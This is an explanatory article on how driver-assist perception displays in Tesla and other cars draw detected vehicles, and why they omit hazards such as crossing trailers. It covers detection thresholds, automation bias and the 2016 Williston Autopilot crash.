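# Driver-Assist Perception Displays and the Hazards They Do Not Show

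## What driver-assist screens draw and where the picture comes from

Many cars with driver assistance draw a small live picture of the road for the driver. It usually shows the car, its lane and the nearby vehicles that the car's software has detected. Some makers put the picture on the instrument panel behind the steering wheel, others on a large screen in the middle of the dashboard.

When driver assistance is on in a 2016 Tesla Model S, the instrument panel shows a drawing of the car in a blue lane. If a truck turns left across a divided highway ahead and the software fails to detect the trailer blocking the road, the panel still shows only the car in its blue lane, just as it would on an open road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash of this kind near Williston, Florida, and reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle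 Control Systems* (2017) that it had found no record of the car's system identifying the truck.

Driver assistance like that on the Model S is Level 2, which means it steers and controls speed together while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. The engineering body SAE International defines the levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, explains them in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and only systems at Level 3 or above take over monitoring the surroundings. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2 because it combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), which holds a set speed and slows for a detected vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

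A perception display is a drawing of the lanes, vehicles and other objects that the car's software has detected. It can have two basic kinds of error: omissions, which are real objects within the depicted area that it does not draw, and false objects, which it draws although they are not on the road.

### From sensor signal to icon

The NTSB divides an automated control system into sensors that measure the surroundings, computers that process the measurements, and actuators that steer, brake and accelerate. A perception display is a separate output of the computers. The system processes sensor data in several stages before it draws an icon for a truck on the road, and it can lose the truck at any stage.

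An object that gives none of a car's sensors a usable signal is lost before any detection software runs. It may be out of range, outside the camera's field of view or hidden behind another vehicle. The 2016 Model S had one forward-looking camera above the rear-view mirror, a radar behind the front bumper and ultrasonic sensors near both bumpers, according to Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual* for that year's software. Tesla lists heavy rain, fog, low sun, oncoming headlights, mud on a sensor and a misaligned bumper among the things that can interfere with them. The shape of the road can also interfere. In an example from IIHS, the lead vehicle (the one ahead in the same lane, which the cruise control follows) vanishes from the display as it crests a hill because the radar has lost it. Tesla's newer cars have seven or eight cameras, but the company still warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)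 Limitations* that the system may miss objects because of their distance, their position or a blocked camera.

The next stage is detection. In a camera system, this is usually done by a neural network trained on many images in which people marked the vehicles. For each new frame, the network produces a list of candidate boxes and gives each a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the pixels in the box resemble the marked examples. The software then discards every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. A trailer seen side-on, in poor contrast and half out of the frame, may well produce a box with a score of 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5, the software discards that box, and a display that draws only accepted boxes shows no sign of it.

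Radar loses objects in a different way. It measures the distance to an object and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast the object and the car are closing on each other. Road signs, bridges and guard rails all return echoes with a closing speed equal to the car's own speed, and a car that braked for each of them would be undrivable. Designers therefore often have the software discount echoes from objects that appear stationary, which can include a crossing truck. If the car travels at speed v and the truck at speed u, the radar measures a closing speed of v cos α + u cos β, where α and β are the angles between each vehicle's direction of travel and the line joining them. For a truck dead ahead that crosses at a right angle, α is 0° and β is 90°, so the second term is zero and the closing speed is v, the same as for a stationary object.

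Objects that really are stationary cause trouble for the same reason. In 2016, Tesla warned owners that TACC might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals one. That case combines two of the losses above, because the lead vehicle hides the stopped one until late and the software tends to discount stationary objects.

The system assigns each remaining candidate a category, such as car, truck, motorcycle, pedestrian or cone. Many detectors do this in the same step as detection, and the network has learned only the categories that its trainers labelled. An overturned trailer or a load of pipes may not closely resemble any of them. If so, it scores low on every category and the system discards it, however large it is.

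The software then tracks objects by linking detections from frame to frame. Because single frames are noisy, it typically accepts an object only after detecting it several times. Suppose the rule is three detections in five frames. If the detector finds a given car in 90% of frames, and each frame is an independent trial, the tracker will accept the car within five frames 99% of the time. For an object detected in only 20% of frames, the figure is 6%. The rule therefore removes most flickering phantoms, but also real objects that are hard to detect. Real frames are far from independent, though. A trailer that the network fails to recognize in one frame will look almost the same a thirtieth of a second later, so waiting for more frames helps less than these figures imply. At 70 mph, the car also travels about five metres in the time a camera recording thirty frames a second takes to capture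 five.

The display software then picks a stock model for the object's category, such as a generic sedan, and places it at the estimated position. Detected objects can still be left out at this stage because the display has no model for their category, they lie outside the area shown, or the designers chose to keep the picture simple. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, notes that Tesla's drawings do not correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and act on, although Tesla keeps the two close. An icon can also be of the wrong type, in the wrong place or late. Some of what the panel shows is inferred. When Autosteer finds no lane markings, the car infers the driving lane from the path of the vehicle ahead, according to Tesla's *Instrument Panel* page for newer Model S cars.

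### Where to set the threshold

A developer could immediately reduce omissions by lowering the confidence threshold, but this would also add false objects. The miss rate is the share of real objects of a given kind, in given conditions, that the system fails to detect. Some of these objects are missed because their scores fall below the threshold, and lowering it lets some of them through. It also lets through more shadows, reflections and roadside clutter, because the software at this point has only the score to go by. Reducing both errors together requires a better detector, one that gives trucks and shadows more clearly different scores.

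Suppose, using invented figures, that on one drive the detector scores 1,000 real vehicles and 100,000 patches of empty scene. At a threshold of 0.6, it misses 5% of the vehicles and accepts one empty patch in 10,000, producing 50 omissions and 10 false objects. At 0.3, it misses 2% of the vehicles and accepts one empty patch in 1,000, producing 20 omissions and 100 false objects. The lower threshold therefore adds 30 real vehicles and 90 false objects to the screen. It adds more false objects than real vehicles because empty patches outnumber vehicles 100 to 1.

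The right threshold for drawing a box depends on how bad each error is. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 30% of the boxes with a score of 0.3 contain a real object. If showing a false object does harm F and omitting a real one does harm M, then drawing a box with score p does (1 − p)F of harm on average, and leaving it out does pM. Drawing does less harm on average whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If an omission is nine times as bad as a false object, the threshold should be 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5.

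F is much larger for braking than for the display, because braking hard for a phantom on a highway can cause a rear-end crash, while a phantom on a screen is a nuisance. The threshold for braking should therefore be higher, and a maker could reasonably draw objects that the car would not brake for. It could also use one threshold for both, which would match the display to the car's behaviour but leave faint detections off the screen. Tesla does not publish its thresholds or say whether the display and the brakes share one.

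In the 2016 manual, Tesla warned owners that TACC cannot detect all objects and may react to vehicles or objects that do not exist.

### What particular screens have drawn

The 2015–16 Model S showed a sparse picture of the road. Tesla described it as a "real-time visualization of the road as detected" by the car's Autopilot components. The manual's key to the panel has fifteen entries, most of them for things like speed, range and gear. Three concern the road scene: the Model S itself, the driving lane, in blue when Autosteer is active, and "the car in front of you (if applicable)". The key lists no other road user. The status icons around the picture, which the NTSB reproduced in its report, were a speedometer symbol that turned blue when TACC was active and a steering wheel that turned blue when Autosteer was active.

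That manual treats a clear area ahead and no detected vehicle as the same condition, though an owner would want to distinguish them. In one passage, TACC holds the set speed "if the area in front of Model S is clear". Further down the same page, it holds the set speed when it detects no vehicle ahead. Only the second description is accurate, because the software cannot distinguish a clear area from one containing a vehicle it has not detected.

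Tesla's 2016 manual has many warnings about TACC and Autosteer, but none beside its description of the driving panel. Tesla later added one under the key on the *Instrument Panel* page for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020. It says that the panel shows surrounding traffic, but "some vehicles may not be displayed", and that drivers should never rely on it to determine whether a vehicle is present. The example is a car in the blind spot, which fits the display's newer features. By then it could show neighbouring lanes and zoom in and out to bring a vehicle in the blind spot into view. The warning doesn't specify how often vehicles are missing from the display or which kinds.

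Tesla's Model 3, launched in 2017, has no instrument panel behind the wheel. The picture of the road appears on the central touchscreen with the map and other controls, so the driver has to look to the side to see it. According to Not a Tesla App, the early drawings showed road markings and some vehicles, and Tesla gradually added more vehicle types, pedestrians and traffic cones.

Other carmakers used the same basic kind of display. IIHS studied the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with Drive Pilot and considered its display typical of those from other companies. The instrument cluster showed whether lane centring was active and whether the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead. An icon for the lead vehicle appeared on detection and disappeared when detection stopped, so the display had the same ambiguity as Tesla's. Most of the volunteers in the study struggled with it when a vehicle ahead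 was still out of range.

Tesla's pictures became much fuller with Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more ambitious Level 2 package, which also drives on city streets. Version 9 of the test software sharply increased the number of objects on the screen. According to Tesla release notes that InsideEVs quoted, when the driver of a car with an instrument panel engages FSD, the side apps disappear, the speed readings move to the bottom and the road scene expands to fill the space. The nickname for this expanded view, "mind of car," suggests that it shows whatever the software is using to drive. That is a stronger claim than the one in the 2016 manual, and later changes to the software made it harder to defend.

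### Recognised categories and occupied space

All these displays relied mainly on a list of known object types. With version 10.69.2 of the FSD test software, Tesla began to draw things that the system could not identify. According to Not a Tesla App, they appear as a pile of debris whose shape does not match the real object. This removes one of the losses in the chain above, because a fallen ladder no longer has to look like a car or a cone to appear on the screen.

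In 2022, Tesla presented a more thorough answer to the same problem, called an occupancy network. According to 42how (2022), the older approach fails to recognise objects outside its training set, gives each category a rectangle of fixed size, and misses overhanging obstacles. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether something solid fills each one, without identifying the object. A trailer across the road would appear as a long row of filled cells whether or not the software has a category for trailers.

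Height is the part of this most relevant to trucks. A flat map of the drivable surface would be a simpler remedy, but 42how points out that such a map handles height poorly. The road under a high trailer is visible and empty, so a flat map could mark it as free, even though a car driving there would hit the trailer at windscreen level. A three-dimensional grid can record empty cells near the ground and full cells a metre above them.

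An occupancy network produces a probability for each cell, so someone still has to choose the threshold above which a cell counts as full. Spray, steam and exhaust can look solid to the network, so a display that drew every doubtful cell would show many objects that aren't there. Occupancy makes unfamiliar shapes less likely to be missed, but distant, hidden or low-contrast objects remain difficult to detect.

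By August 2022, according to a thread by Ashok Elluswamy that Teslarati reproduced, Tesla was already using the predictions to prevent collisions as well as to draw the display. Elluswamy, who leads AI work at Tesla, gave the example of drivers who floor the accelerator in mistake for the brake, and said about 40 such crashes were prevented a day. The debris drawings probably came out of the same work, though the accounts of the two do not connect them. The US edition of Tesla's current limitations page lists debris in the road, turns across high-speed cross traffic, and "rare objects such as trailers, ramps, cargo, open doors" that protrude from vehicles among the situations in which the driver may have to step in.

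### When one network drives the car

This account of how detections become icons assumes that the car's software turns sensor data into a list of objects, and that the planning software gets its information about the road from that list. A display that draws the list then shows roughly what the car is acting on, so a truck missing from the screen is probably missing from the plan as well.

Tesla has since abandoned that design. In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) described a single large network that takes in raw video and other sensor data and outputs the next action, without explicitly perceiving vehicles or road boundaries along the way. By his rough count, thirty seconds of input from all the cameras comes to about two billion tokens (units of data), which the network must reduce to about two, the next steering and acceleration commands. He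 conceded that the older modular approach was much easier to debug, but objected that its interface between perception and planning is badly defined and loses information, such as how uncertain the system is about what it has detected. That interface is the list of objects that a conventional perception display uses to draw its icons.

The network can still produce such a list. Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt the same model to predict objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or three-dimensional occupancy, which helps them interpret it. But in the car, he said, only the control actions matter, and "everything else is auxiliary". In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he described the same architecture but gave the additional outputs a somewhat larger role, saying that they are used for debugging and can be thought of as reasoning traces that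 help produce the correct action.

If the icons come from an auxiliary output, the picture and the driving are two products of one network, and either can be wrong alone. The car might brake for a truck that never appears on the screen, or draw the truck and fail to brake for it. Such mismatches should arguably be rare, because Tesla trains the whole network together. In a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that the gradients, the correction signals in training, run all the way from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Outputs that share most of their internal computation tend to share mistakes, so if the early layers miss the truck, both the drawing and the braking will probably suffer. The two outputs could still disagree in a particular case, however, and neither talk covers the screen in the customer's car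 or names the outputs that feed it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published more about its systems than Tesla has. Its research model *EMMA* (2024) takes camera images and generates future trajectories, detected objects and road layout as separate outputs, so Tesla is not alone in separating driving from describing the scene. For its commercial fleet, Waymo kept a module that breaks the scene into individual objects, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Waymo trains that module together with the rest of the network, but engineers can still check its output against the objects that were really there. The same article suggests that Tesla and the British developer Wayve may be playing down how modular their own systems are. If they are, Tesla's screen may be closer to the driving decision than Elluswamy's account implies,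 but outsiders cannot determine whether this is the case.

Tesla's newest display, Tesla Reality View, reached early-access users in November 2026 with FSD version 15. It recreates the surrounding street in real time and shows where the car plans to turn or park, as Nedelea describes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The picture therefore combines perception with the car's plan. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reports in *四大工程秘密* that a nearly photographic scene has replaced the plain grey models, including the buildings along the street and the coloured lights in roadside trees. According to Elon Musk, cited in Seyfferth (2026), *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, an AI model with a billion parameters generates this view as video.

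A generated picture could well reduce one kind of omission, since an object no longer needs its own stock icon to appear. But a video model has to fill every part of the frame, so where it fails to reproduce an object, it would naturally draw more road instead of leaving a blank as an icon display does. It could also, in principle, add objects that are not there. Whether Reality View makes either error often enough to matter is unknown, because Tesla has published no miss rate for it, overall or by object type, and no measurement of how often the displayed scene disagrees with the network that drives the car.

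## What an empty lane on the screen does and does not tell the driver

Without a published miss rate, drivers have to judge for themselves how far to trust an empty lane on the screen. The case against trusting it runs as follows:

1. A perception display draws an empty lane when the road is clear, when an object is beyond the sensors' range, and when the software has missed an object within range.
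2. The picture looks the same each time, so the driver cannot tell from it which of these has happened.
3. How much an empty lane should reassure the driver therefore depends on how often the system misses whatever might be there, and that rate differs between kinds of object.
4. Drivers see the display mostly while following other cars, which it usually draws, so they will tend to expect the same of objects it often misses.
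5. If the brakes use the same detections as the screen, the car will not brake for an object that the screen leaves out.

If all of this is right, the screen will mislead drivers most when they have to brake for themselves. An empty lane on the screen is ambiguous because of how the software makes icons, but we would need evidence to know what drivers expect and whether automatic braking misses the same hazards that the screen fails to show.

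### How much an empty lane should reassure

Bayes' rule gives the chance of something once new evidence is in. Let p be the chance, before the driver looks at the screen, that something is blocking the lane ahead. The miss rate m is the chance that the screen shows an empty lane when something is there, and the false-object rate f is the chance that it shows an object in a lane that is really clear. Then:

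chance of a hazard given an empty lane = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The numerator is the chance that a hazard exists and the screen doesn't show it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the lane is clear and the screen shows it as clear, which together make up the total chance of an empty picture.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 1 in 10,000 and f is close to zero. In 100 million glances, there will be 10,000 hazards. If m is 1%, the screen misses 100 of them, and it also shows an empty lane in almost 100 million glances when the lane is clear. The chance of a hazard in a lane shown as empty is then about 1 in a million, a hundredth of what it was before the glance. If m is 50%, the chance is 1 in 20,000. If m is 100%, it is still 1 in 10,000, so seeing an empty lane on the screen gives the driver no information about hazards.

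The result depends almost entirely on m. False objects have little effect. Even if the screen drew one in 10% of clear lanes, the chance would rise only from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

A wrong estimate of m is more dangerous when the driver already suspects an obstacle. Suppose a driver glimpses a pale shape across the road and puts p, the chance that it is a truck, at 50%, but the screen shows an empty lane. If the driver believes that m is 1%, the rule lowers the chance of a truck to about 1%. If m for such trucks is really 100%, the chance is still 50%, and the driver has dismissed the danger by applying the rule correctly to the wrong value of m. Low sun and poor contrast also make objects harder for both people and cameras to see, so m is likely to be higher than usual when a driver most wants to check the screen.

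### Followed cars and crossing trailers

Drivers can only estimate the miss rate, m, from experience, and most of that experience is of cars they have followed. If a driver checked the screen behind 1,000 cars and found an icon for every one, and each check were an independent trial, the driver could be 95% confident that the miss rate for followed cars was below 0.3%. That record provides almost no evidence about trailers crossing the road, which have a different shape on camera and return a radar echo that the software may discount. Even a driver who had seen ten crossing trucks, all of them shown on the screen, could rule out only miss rates above 26% with the same confidence.

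In track tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, the Tesla Model S avoided a crash in most of the rear-end tests, according to the NTSB. But neither it nor a 2015 Mercedes C300 responded effectively when the target vehicle drove straight across its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA also asked a dozen companies about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it calculates that a collision is imminent. None indicated that its systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

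These tests measured braking, not what the screen displayed, so they do not give m for any screen. The 2016 Model S manual lists an icon only for the car in front, so the Model S screen may well have left out a crossing truck even when the software detected it. Newer cars should do better. Elluswamy has said that Tesla's single large network made emergency braking for crossing vehicles possible.

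The types of hazard that the screen misses most often make up a larger share of missed hazards than of all hazards. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, 95 are vehicles ahead in the same lane, which the screen misses 1% of the time, and five are crossing trailers, which it always misses. It will miss about one of the vehicles and all five trailers, so trailers are 5% of all hazards but 84% of the hazards it misses. A driver who sees an empty lane on the screen and wonders what it might have missed should therefore think first of unusual objects, and ordinary driving gives little practice in that.

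A system can miss the same object on repeated approaches, as well as in successive camera frames. In August 2026, InsideEVs reported on a driver using FSD at night who had to stop manually for a fallen tree because the car did not slow down. The driver repeated the approach three more times, with the same result. If the car had an even chance of reacting on each approach, it would fail four times in a row one time in sixteen. A driver who notices a miss should not count on the system to catch the object a moment later.

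### When the screen and the brakes miss the same object

Suppose the display misses one object in 100, and so does the braking software. If the two failed independently, the display would show 99 of every 100 objects the braking software missed, which would make it an excellent warning device. If both used the same detections, it would show none of them. The display would be 99% accurate in either case, so an owner who checked it on ordinary traffic could not tell which design the car had.

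The NTSB found that in the Williston crash, the system did not detect the truck, so the car did not slow down, the forward collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate.

The screen and the brakes do not always agree, though, so there are four possible combinations:

| | The car acts on the object | The car does not act on the object |
|---|---|---|
| **The screen shows it** | Cruise control slows for a lead vehicle that has an icon | The software detects a crossing vehicle but has no braking response for it, or wrongly judges that it will stay out of the way |
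| **The screen does not show it** | The car slows for a speed bump that has no icon, or brakes for an object it cannot classify | The software misses a trailer, so there is neither an icon nor any braking |

The argument from shared failure concerns only the bottom right of the table. The bottom left counts against it, because there the car responds to something the screen does not show. According to Not a Tesla App, cars with the FSD test software reacted to speed bumps for several versions before Tesla added an icon for them. The NTSB says the 2015 Model S's cruise control also included an automatic emergency braking (AEB) function that could respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too.

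The car might therefore still have braked when that car's screen showed an empty lane. Requiring two sensors to agree helps prevent braking for objects that aren't there, but it also makes misses more common. If each sensor independently missed 20% of such objects, the system would miss 36% of them. A crossing trailer can be hard for both sensors to detect, and the function did not help at Williston. In any case, drivers cannot tell from an empty lane on the screen whether the car is about to brake.

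Showing an object that the car will ignore may mislead a driver more than showing an empty lane, because the icon gives the driver a reason to expect braking. Tesla's colours help a little. In the version that Not a Tesla App describes, the lead vehicle is a darker grey, a vehicle in the car's planned path turns blue, and one that calls for immediate action turns red. A driver who knows the colours can tell something about how the software is interpreting each vehicle, but only if the software has detected it.

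When one large network drives a car, the car can also act for reasons that no icon would show. In a clip that Elluswamy showed in 2026, a Tesla began to slow as the vehicle in front lost control on a slippery road. That vehicle was moving out of the Tesla's path, but it could hit the barrier and come back. A display of current positions would have shown little reason to brake.

A car may also act on a false object that appears on its screen. InsideEVs described a test drive in the rain in which a Model 3's screen showed a road shoulder where none existed, and the car tried to make a U-turn there. Such cases suggest that the display and the driving system often share errors, though nobody outside the companies has measured how often.

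### Why people stop checking

Hazards missing from the display matter mainly because drivers may watch the road less closely when they have one. In the 1990s, psychologists studying aircraft cockpits began to doubt that people stay as watchful when they use automated aids. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked on the problem with NASA, called this reduced vigilance automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. If a display leaves out a hazard, the omission error is the driver's failure to notice the hazard, not the system's failure to show it.

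Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for events that needed a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

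The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it, because it helped with the events it announced. A perception display could likewise help drivers on most trips and still make them slower to notice the rare truck it fails to show.

A missing announcement resembles a missing icon, but the students, who were at desktop computers, had to look over at a gauge to discover an event, whereas a driver looking ahead can easily see a truck across the road. But the students' aid failed on 6% of events within about an hour. A driver may go for months without meeting a dangerous omission, and has less reason to keep checking.

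Skitka tested whether warning people reduces these errors in a second experiment, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Some received training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They made fewer commission errors than people with ordinary training, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84, but no fewer omission errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside the aid's instructions reduced either kind of error. The prompt's failure to reduce omission errors is unsurprising, because an aid that misses an event gives no instruction for the prompt to accompany. A line in an owner's manual saying that some vehicles may not appear is a weaker measure than any of these.

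The problem is usually called overreliance, which means trusting automation with more than it can do, so that the driver stops checking. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word can mislead. They reviewed research on automation bias, along with their own findings from health care, and argued that people miss what an alerting system misses for several reasons, not all of which training can fix. Skitka's figures give this some support. The students with the aid thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underrated the aid and still missed events when it failed, so an inflated opinion of it cannot be the whole explanation. Correcting a driver's beliefs about the display may therefore not be enough to keep the driver watching the road.

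### What a driver can learn from the screen's mistakes

Defenders of perception displays can reply that a car without one gives the driver even less information. Its software makes the same mistakes, and the driver finds out only when the car does something wrong. A display reveals many of these mistakes earlier. The driver may see a lane line in the wrong place, a phantom car, or the icon for the vehicle ahead disappearing while the vehicle is still there. Futurism describes a drive in a Model 3 during which Arthur Maltin pointed out inaccuracies and blind spots in the display to Miles Klee, a reporter for *Rolling Stone*. Maltin works for a public relations firm that represents a campaign against Tesla's software, so he had a motive to look for errors and knew what to look for. An ordinary driver would need to compare the screen with the road in the same way, without taking too much attention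 from the road.

A well-designed display can also show when the system is nearing its limits. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a continuous display with 24 drivers in a simulator. It showed how fast they were closing on the vehicle ahead and how hard the cruise control could brake. In heavy traffic, drivers with the display turned the cruise control off in good time and braked sooner. But the display could not have shown this information for a vehicle that the system had failed to detect.

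An empty lane on the screen can mean that the lane is clear or that the system has missed something, and the driver can often tell which by looking at the road. If there is a truck ahead that the screen doesn't show, its absence is a warning that the car may not brake. This warning is useful only if the driver sees the truck first, then checks the screen, and still has time to stop. It could help drivers who would otherwise wait to see whether the car reacts, but those who brake as soon as they see the truck don't need it.

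A driver at high speed has little time to notice that a truck blocking the lane is missing from the display. Suppose the display normally draws trucks within 150 metres. A truck farther away than that may be missing only because it is out of range. At 70 mph, a car covers 150 metres in just under five seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs about 118 metres to stop. That leaves 32 metres, or about one second, for the driver to look down, notice that something is missing and decide to brake. Drivers have more time at lower speeds or if they are already slowing down.

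Comparing the screen with the road may help a driver more over months than in an emergency. A driver who does it regularly in safe conditions could discover that the system draws sedans well and trailers badly, and take over early whenever a trailer is about to cross. The fallen-tree driver learned something similar about one obstacle by driving at a tree four times and watching how the car behaved. Learning from the screen is safer, but the driver has to notice which kinds of object the display gets wrong, not just how often it is right, and meet enough of the rare kinds to see a pattern.

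Drivers can learn more easily from false objects than from omissions. They notice when the car brakes for something that isn't there, and Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* tells owners to expect this from the cruise control. An omission usually has no consequence, because most trucks that the software misses are out of the way before the car arrives. In those cases, drivers notice the omission only if they happen to compare the screen with the road at that moment.

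Drivers may misremember what the screen showed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A driver could similarly recall a truck's icon that never appeared, because there should have been one. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Drivers who already feel responsible may compare the screen with the road unprompted, and a reminder may do little for the rest.

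Better software also gives drivers fewer errors to learn from. Tesla claims that FSD version 15 cut critical interventions 25-fold, although Nedelea notes that the company gives no baseline. If drivers also saw mistakes on the screen 25 times less often, someone who used to see one a month would now see one about every two years. The software would probably have changed several times in between, so what the driver had learned about trailers might no longer be true.

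## The crossing-truck crashes at Williston and Delray Beach

In two fatal crashes in Florida, Teslas on Autopilot drove under trailers that were crossing the road, and neither car braked. Both cars had a screen that drew the road ahead, so a display showing an empty lane might have misled the drivers. Investigators recovered detailed logs of how the cars moved and some evidence of what their software detected, but they learned much less about what the drivers were looking at.

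### Williston, May 7, 2016

On a clear Saturday afternoon, Josh Brown was driving a 2015 Model S east on US Highway 27A, a divided road with two lanes each way and a 65 mph limit. An oncoming truck pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer turned left across Brown's side of the road at a junction without traffic lights. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, losing its roof. Brown, who was 40, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

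Tesla gave the NTSB the car's data for the 42 hours before the crash. The final trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During that time, the steering wheel sensor detected Brown's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The panel also displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, so Brown was probably touching the wheel mainly when prompted.

Six of those seven messages went unanswered long enough for a chime to sound. The chime comes 15 seconds after the message, according to *ODI Resume* (2017), NHTSA's closing report on its investigation. Brown may have seen the messages and ignored them, or may not have looked at the panel for 15 seconds at a time. If Brown rarely looked at the panel, its picture of the road can't have had much influence.

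Brown turned Autosteer on for the last time about 6.2 minutes before the crash. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. TACC detected a lead vehicle seven times during the trip, but not in the final 95 seconds. The logs show no braking or substantial change in steering before the impact, and no sign that the software had identified the truck.

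### When an empty lane would have become wrong

The NTSB does not report what the instrument panel displayed. The panel had an icon for the car in front, and the logs show that TACC detected no such car for 95 seconds, so the panel probably showed an empty blue lane for all of that time. It may have been able to display a little more than the owner's manual lists, because NHTSA's caption to a picture of the panel mentions lane lines, other vehicles and objects that the ultrasonic sensors detect. Even so, it would not have shown a truck that the software never identified.

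At 74 mph, or about 33 metres a second, the car travelled about 3.1 km in those 95 seconds. A crest in the road hid the junction for about the first 2.8 km, or 85 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the sight line to the point of impact was 1,132 feet (345 metres), which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

The car's data roughly confirm this. The power demanded of the motor began to fall 9.7 seconds before the collision, as it would when the car started downhill. At 74 mph, the descent would have begun about 320 metres before the point of impact.

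NHTSA's crash investigators measured the view at the site with a similar car and truck. Herrera (2018) reported in *Special Crash Investigations Program* that a driver at about Brown's eye height could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet away and all of it from 961 feet, or 13 and 9 seconds away at 74 mph. Herrera also measured 740 feet, or 6.8 seconds, from the hillcrest to the near side of the junction, and concluded that Brown had about seven seconds or more to act. The estimates differ partly because they use different starting points, but in all of them the truck is out of sight for more than 80 of the 95 seconds.

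Brown had less than 10.4 seconds to react to a truck in his path, because the truck had not yet entered his lane when his car came over the crest. A witness driving behind the truck told the NTSB that the car crested the hill before the truck began its turn. The truck driver gave NHTSA's investigators two accounts. In the first, the driver had not seen the Tesla. In the second, the driver had stopped, begun to turn with no vehicle in sight, and then, while accelerating, noticed the Tesla coming over the crest.

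The damage gives a better idea of when the truck blocked the lane. The NTSB calculated that the car hit the truck about 45 feet behind the front of the tractor, so the truck had traveled about that far since entering the car's path. Its speed is unknown because someone moved the truck the next day and the engine's record of the crash became unavailable. At 7 to 15 mph, it would have taken between 2 and 4.5 seconds to travel that distance.

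If the panel showed an empty lane throughout the last 95 seconds, it was accurate for more than 90 of them. It became wrong in the last few seconds, when the truck entered the lane, but the display would not have changed. If Brown had glanced down six seconds before the impact, he would have seen a lane correctly shown as empty, though a truck was about to enter it.

Even a perfectly working panel might not have saved Brown if it showed only what was in the car's own lane. If the truck was moving at 11 mph, it entered the car's path 2.8 seconds before impact, when the car was 93 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g needs about 129 metres to stop from 74 mph, so the car would still have hit the trailer at about 50 mph. To be useful, the display would have had to show the truck while it was still in the median, or predict its path.

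People make such predictions easily when they are watching the road. The witness behind the truck remembered thinking that the car would need to slow down. In its own report, NHTSA gives the ability to anticipate what other drivers will do as one reason why an attentive person has better situation awareness than the car in most of the crashes it reviewed. (Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next.)

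### Why the car did not respond to the truck

Tesla's first public explanation was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky (quoted in The Daily Beast, 2016). The claim about the driver was a guess, because the logs show that Brown did not brake but cannot show what he saw. The NTSB put the sun high in the sky behind the car, and the witness said that glare was not a problem. Tesla's explanation could still be right, since a white trailer in full sun can blend into a pale sky without glare.

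NHTSA's explanation has more to do with the system's purpose. The camera's processor, an EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye, classified vehicles using a large collection of rear-end images, which did not include the side of a trailer as a valid target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, which the truck was not. The system would brake only if the camera and the radar agreed. Tesla likewise told NHTSA in writing that the warning and braking functions were built to detect vehicles "moving in the same general direction" as the car.

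In NHTSA's track tests, the Model S failed to respond effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path, which helps to separate the two explanations. If the car had missed the Williston truck only because white paint blended into a bright sky, it should have responded better to the dummy. It probably would have failed to brake for a darker trailer too. The low contrast may have made detection harder, but it is not needed to explain the crash.

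Engineers had known about the problem for years. In a project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a group of carmakers, developed tests for automatic braking. Its 2011 report found that in the test where one vehicle crosses straight in front of another, the system usually recognised the crossing vehicle very late or not at all before impact. The crossing vehicle was in view too briefly for the system to assess the threat and brake.

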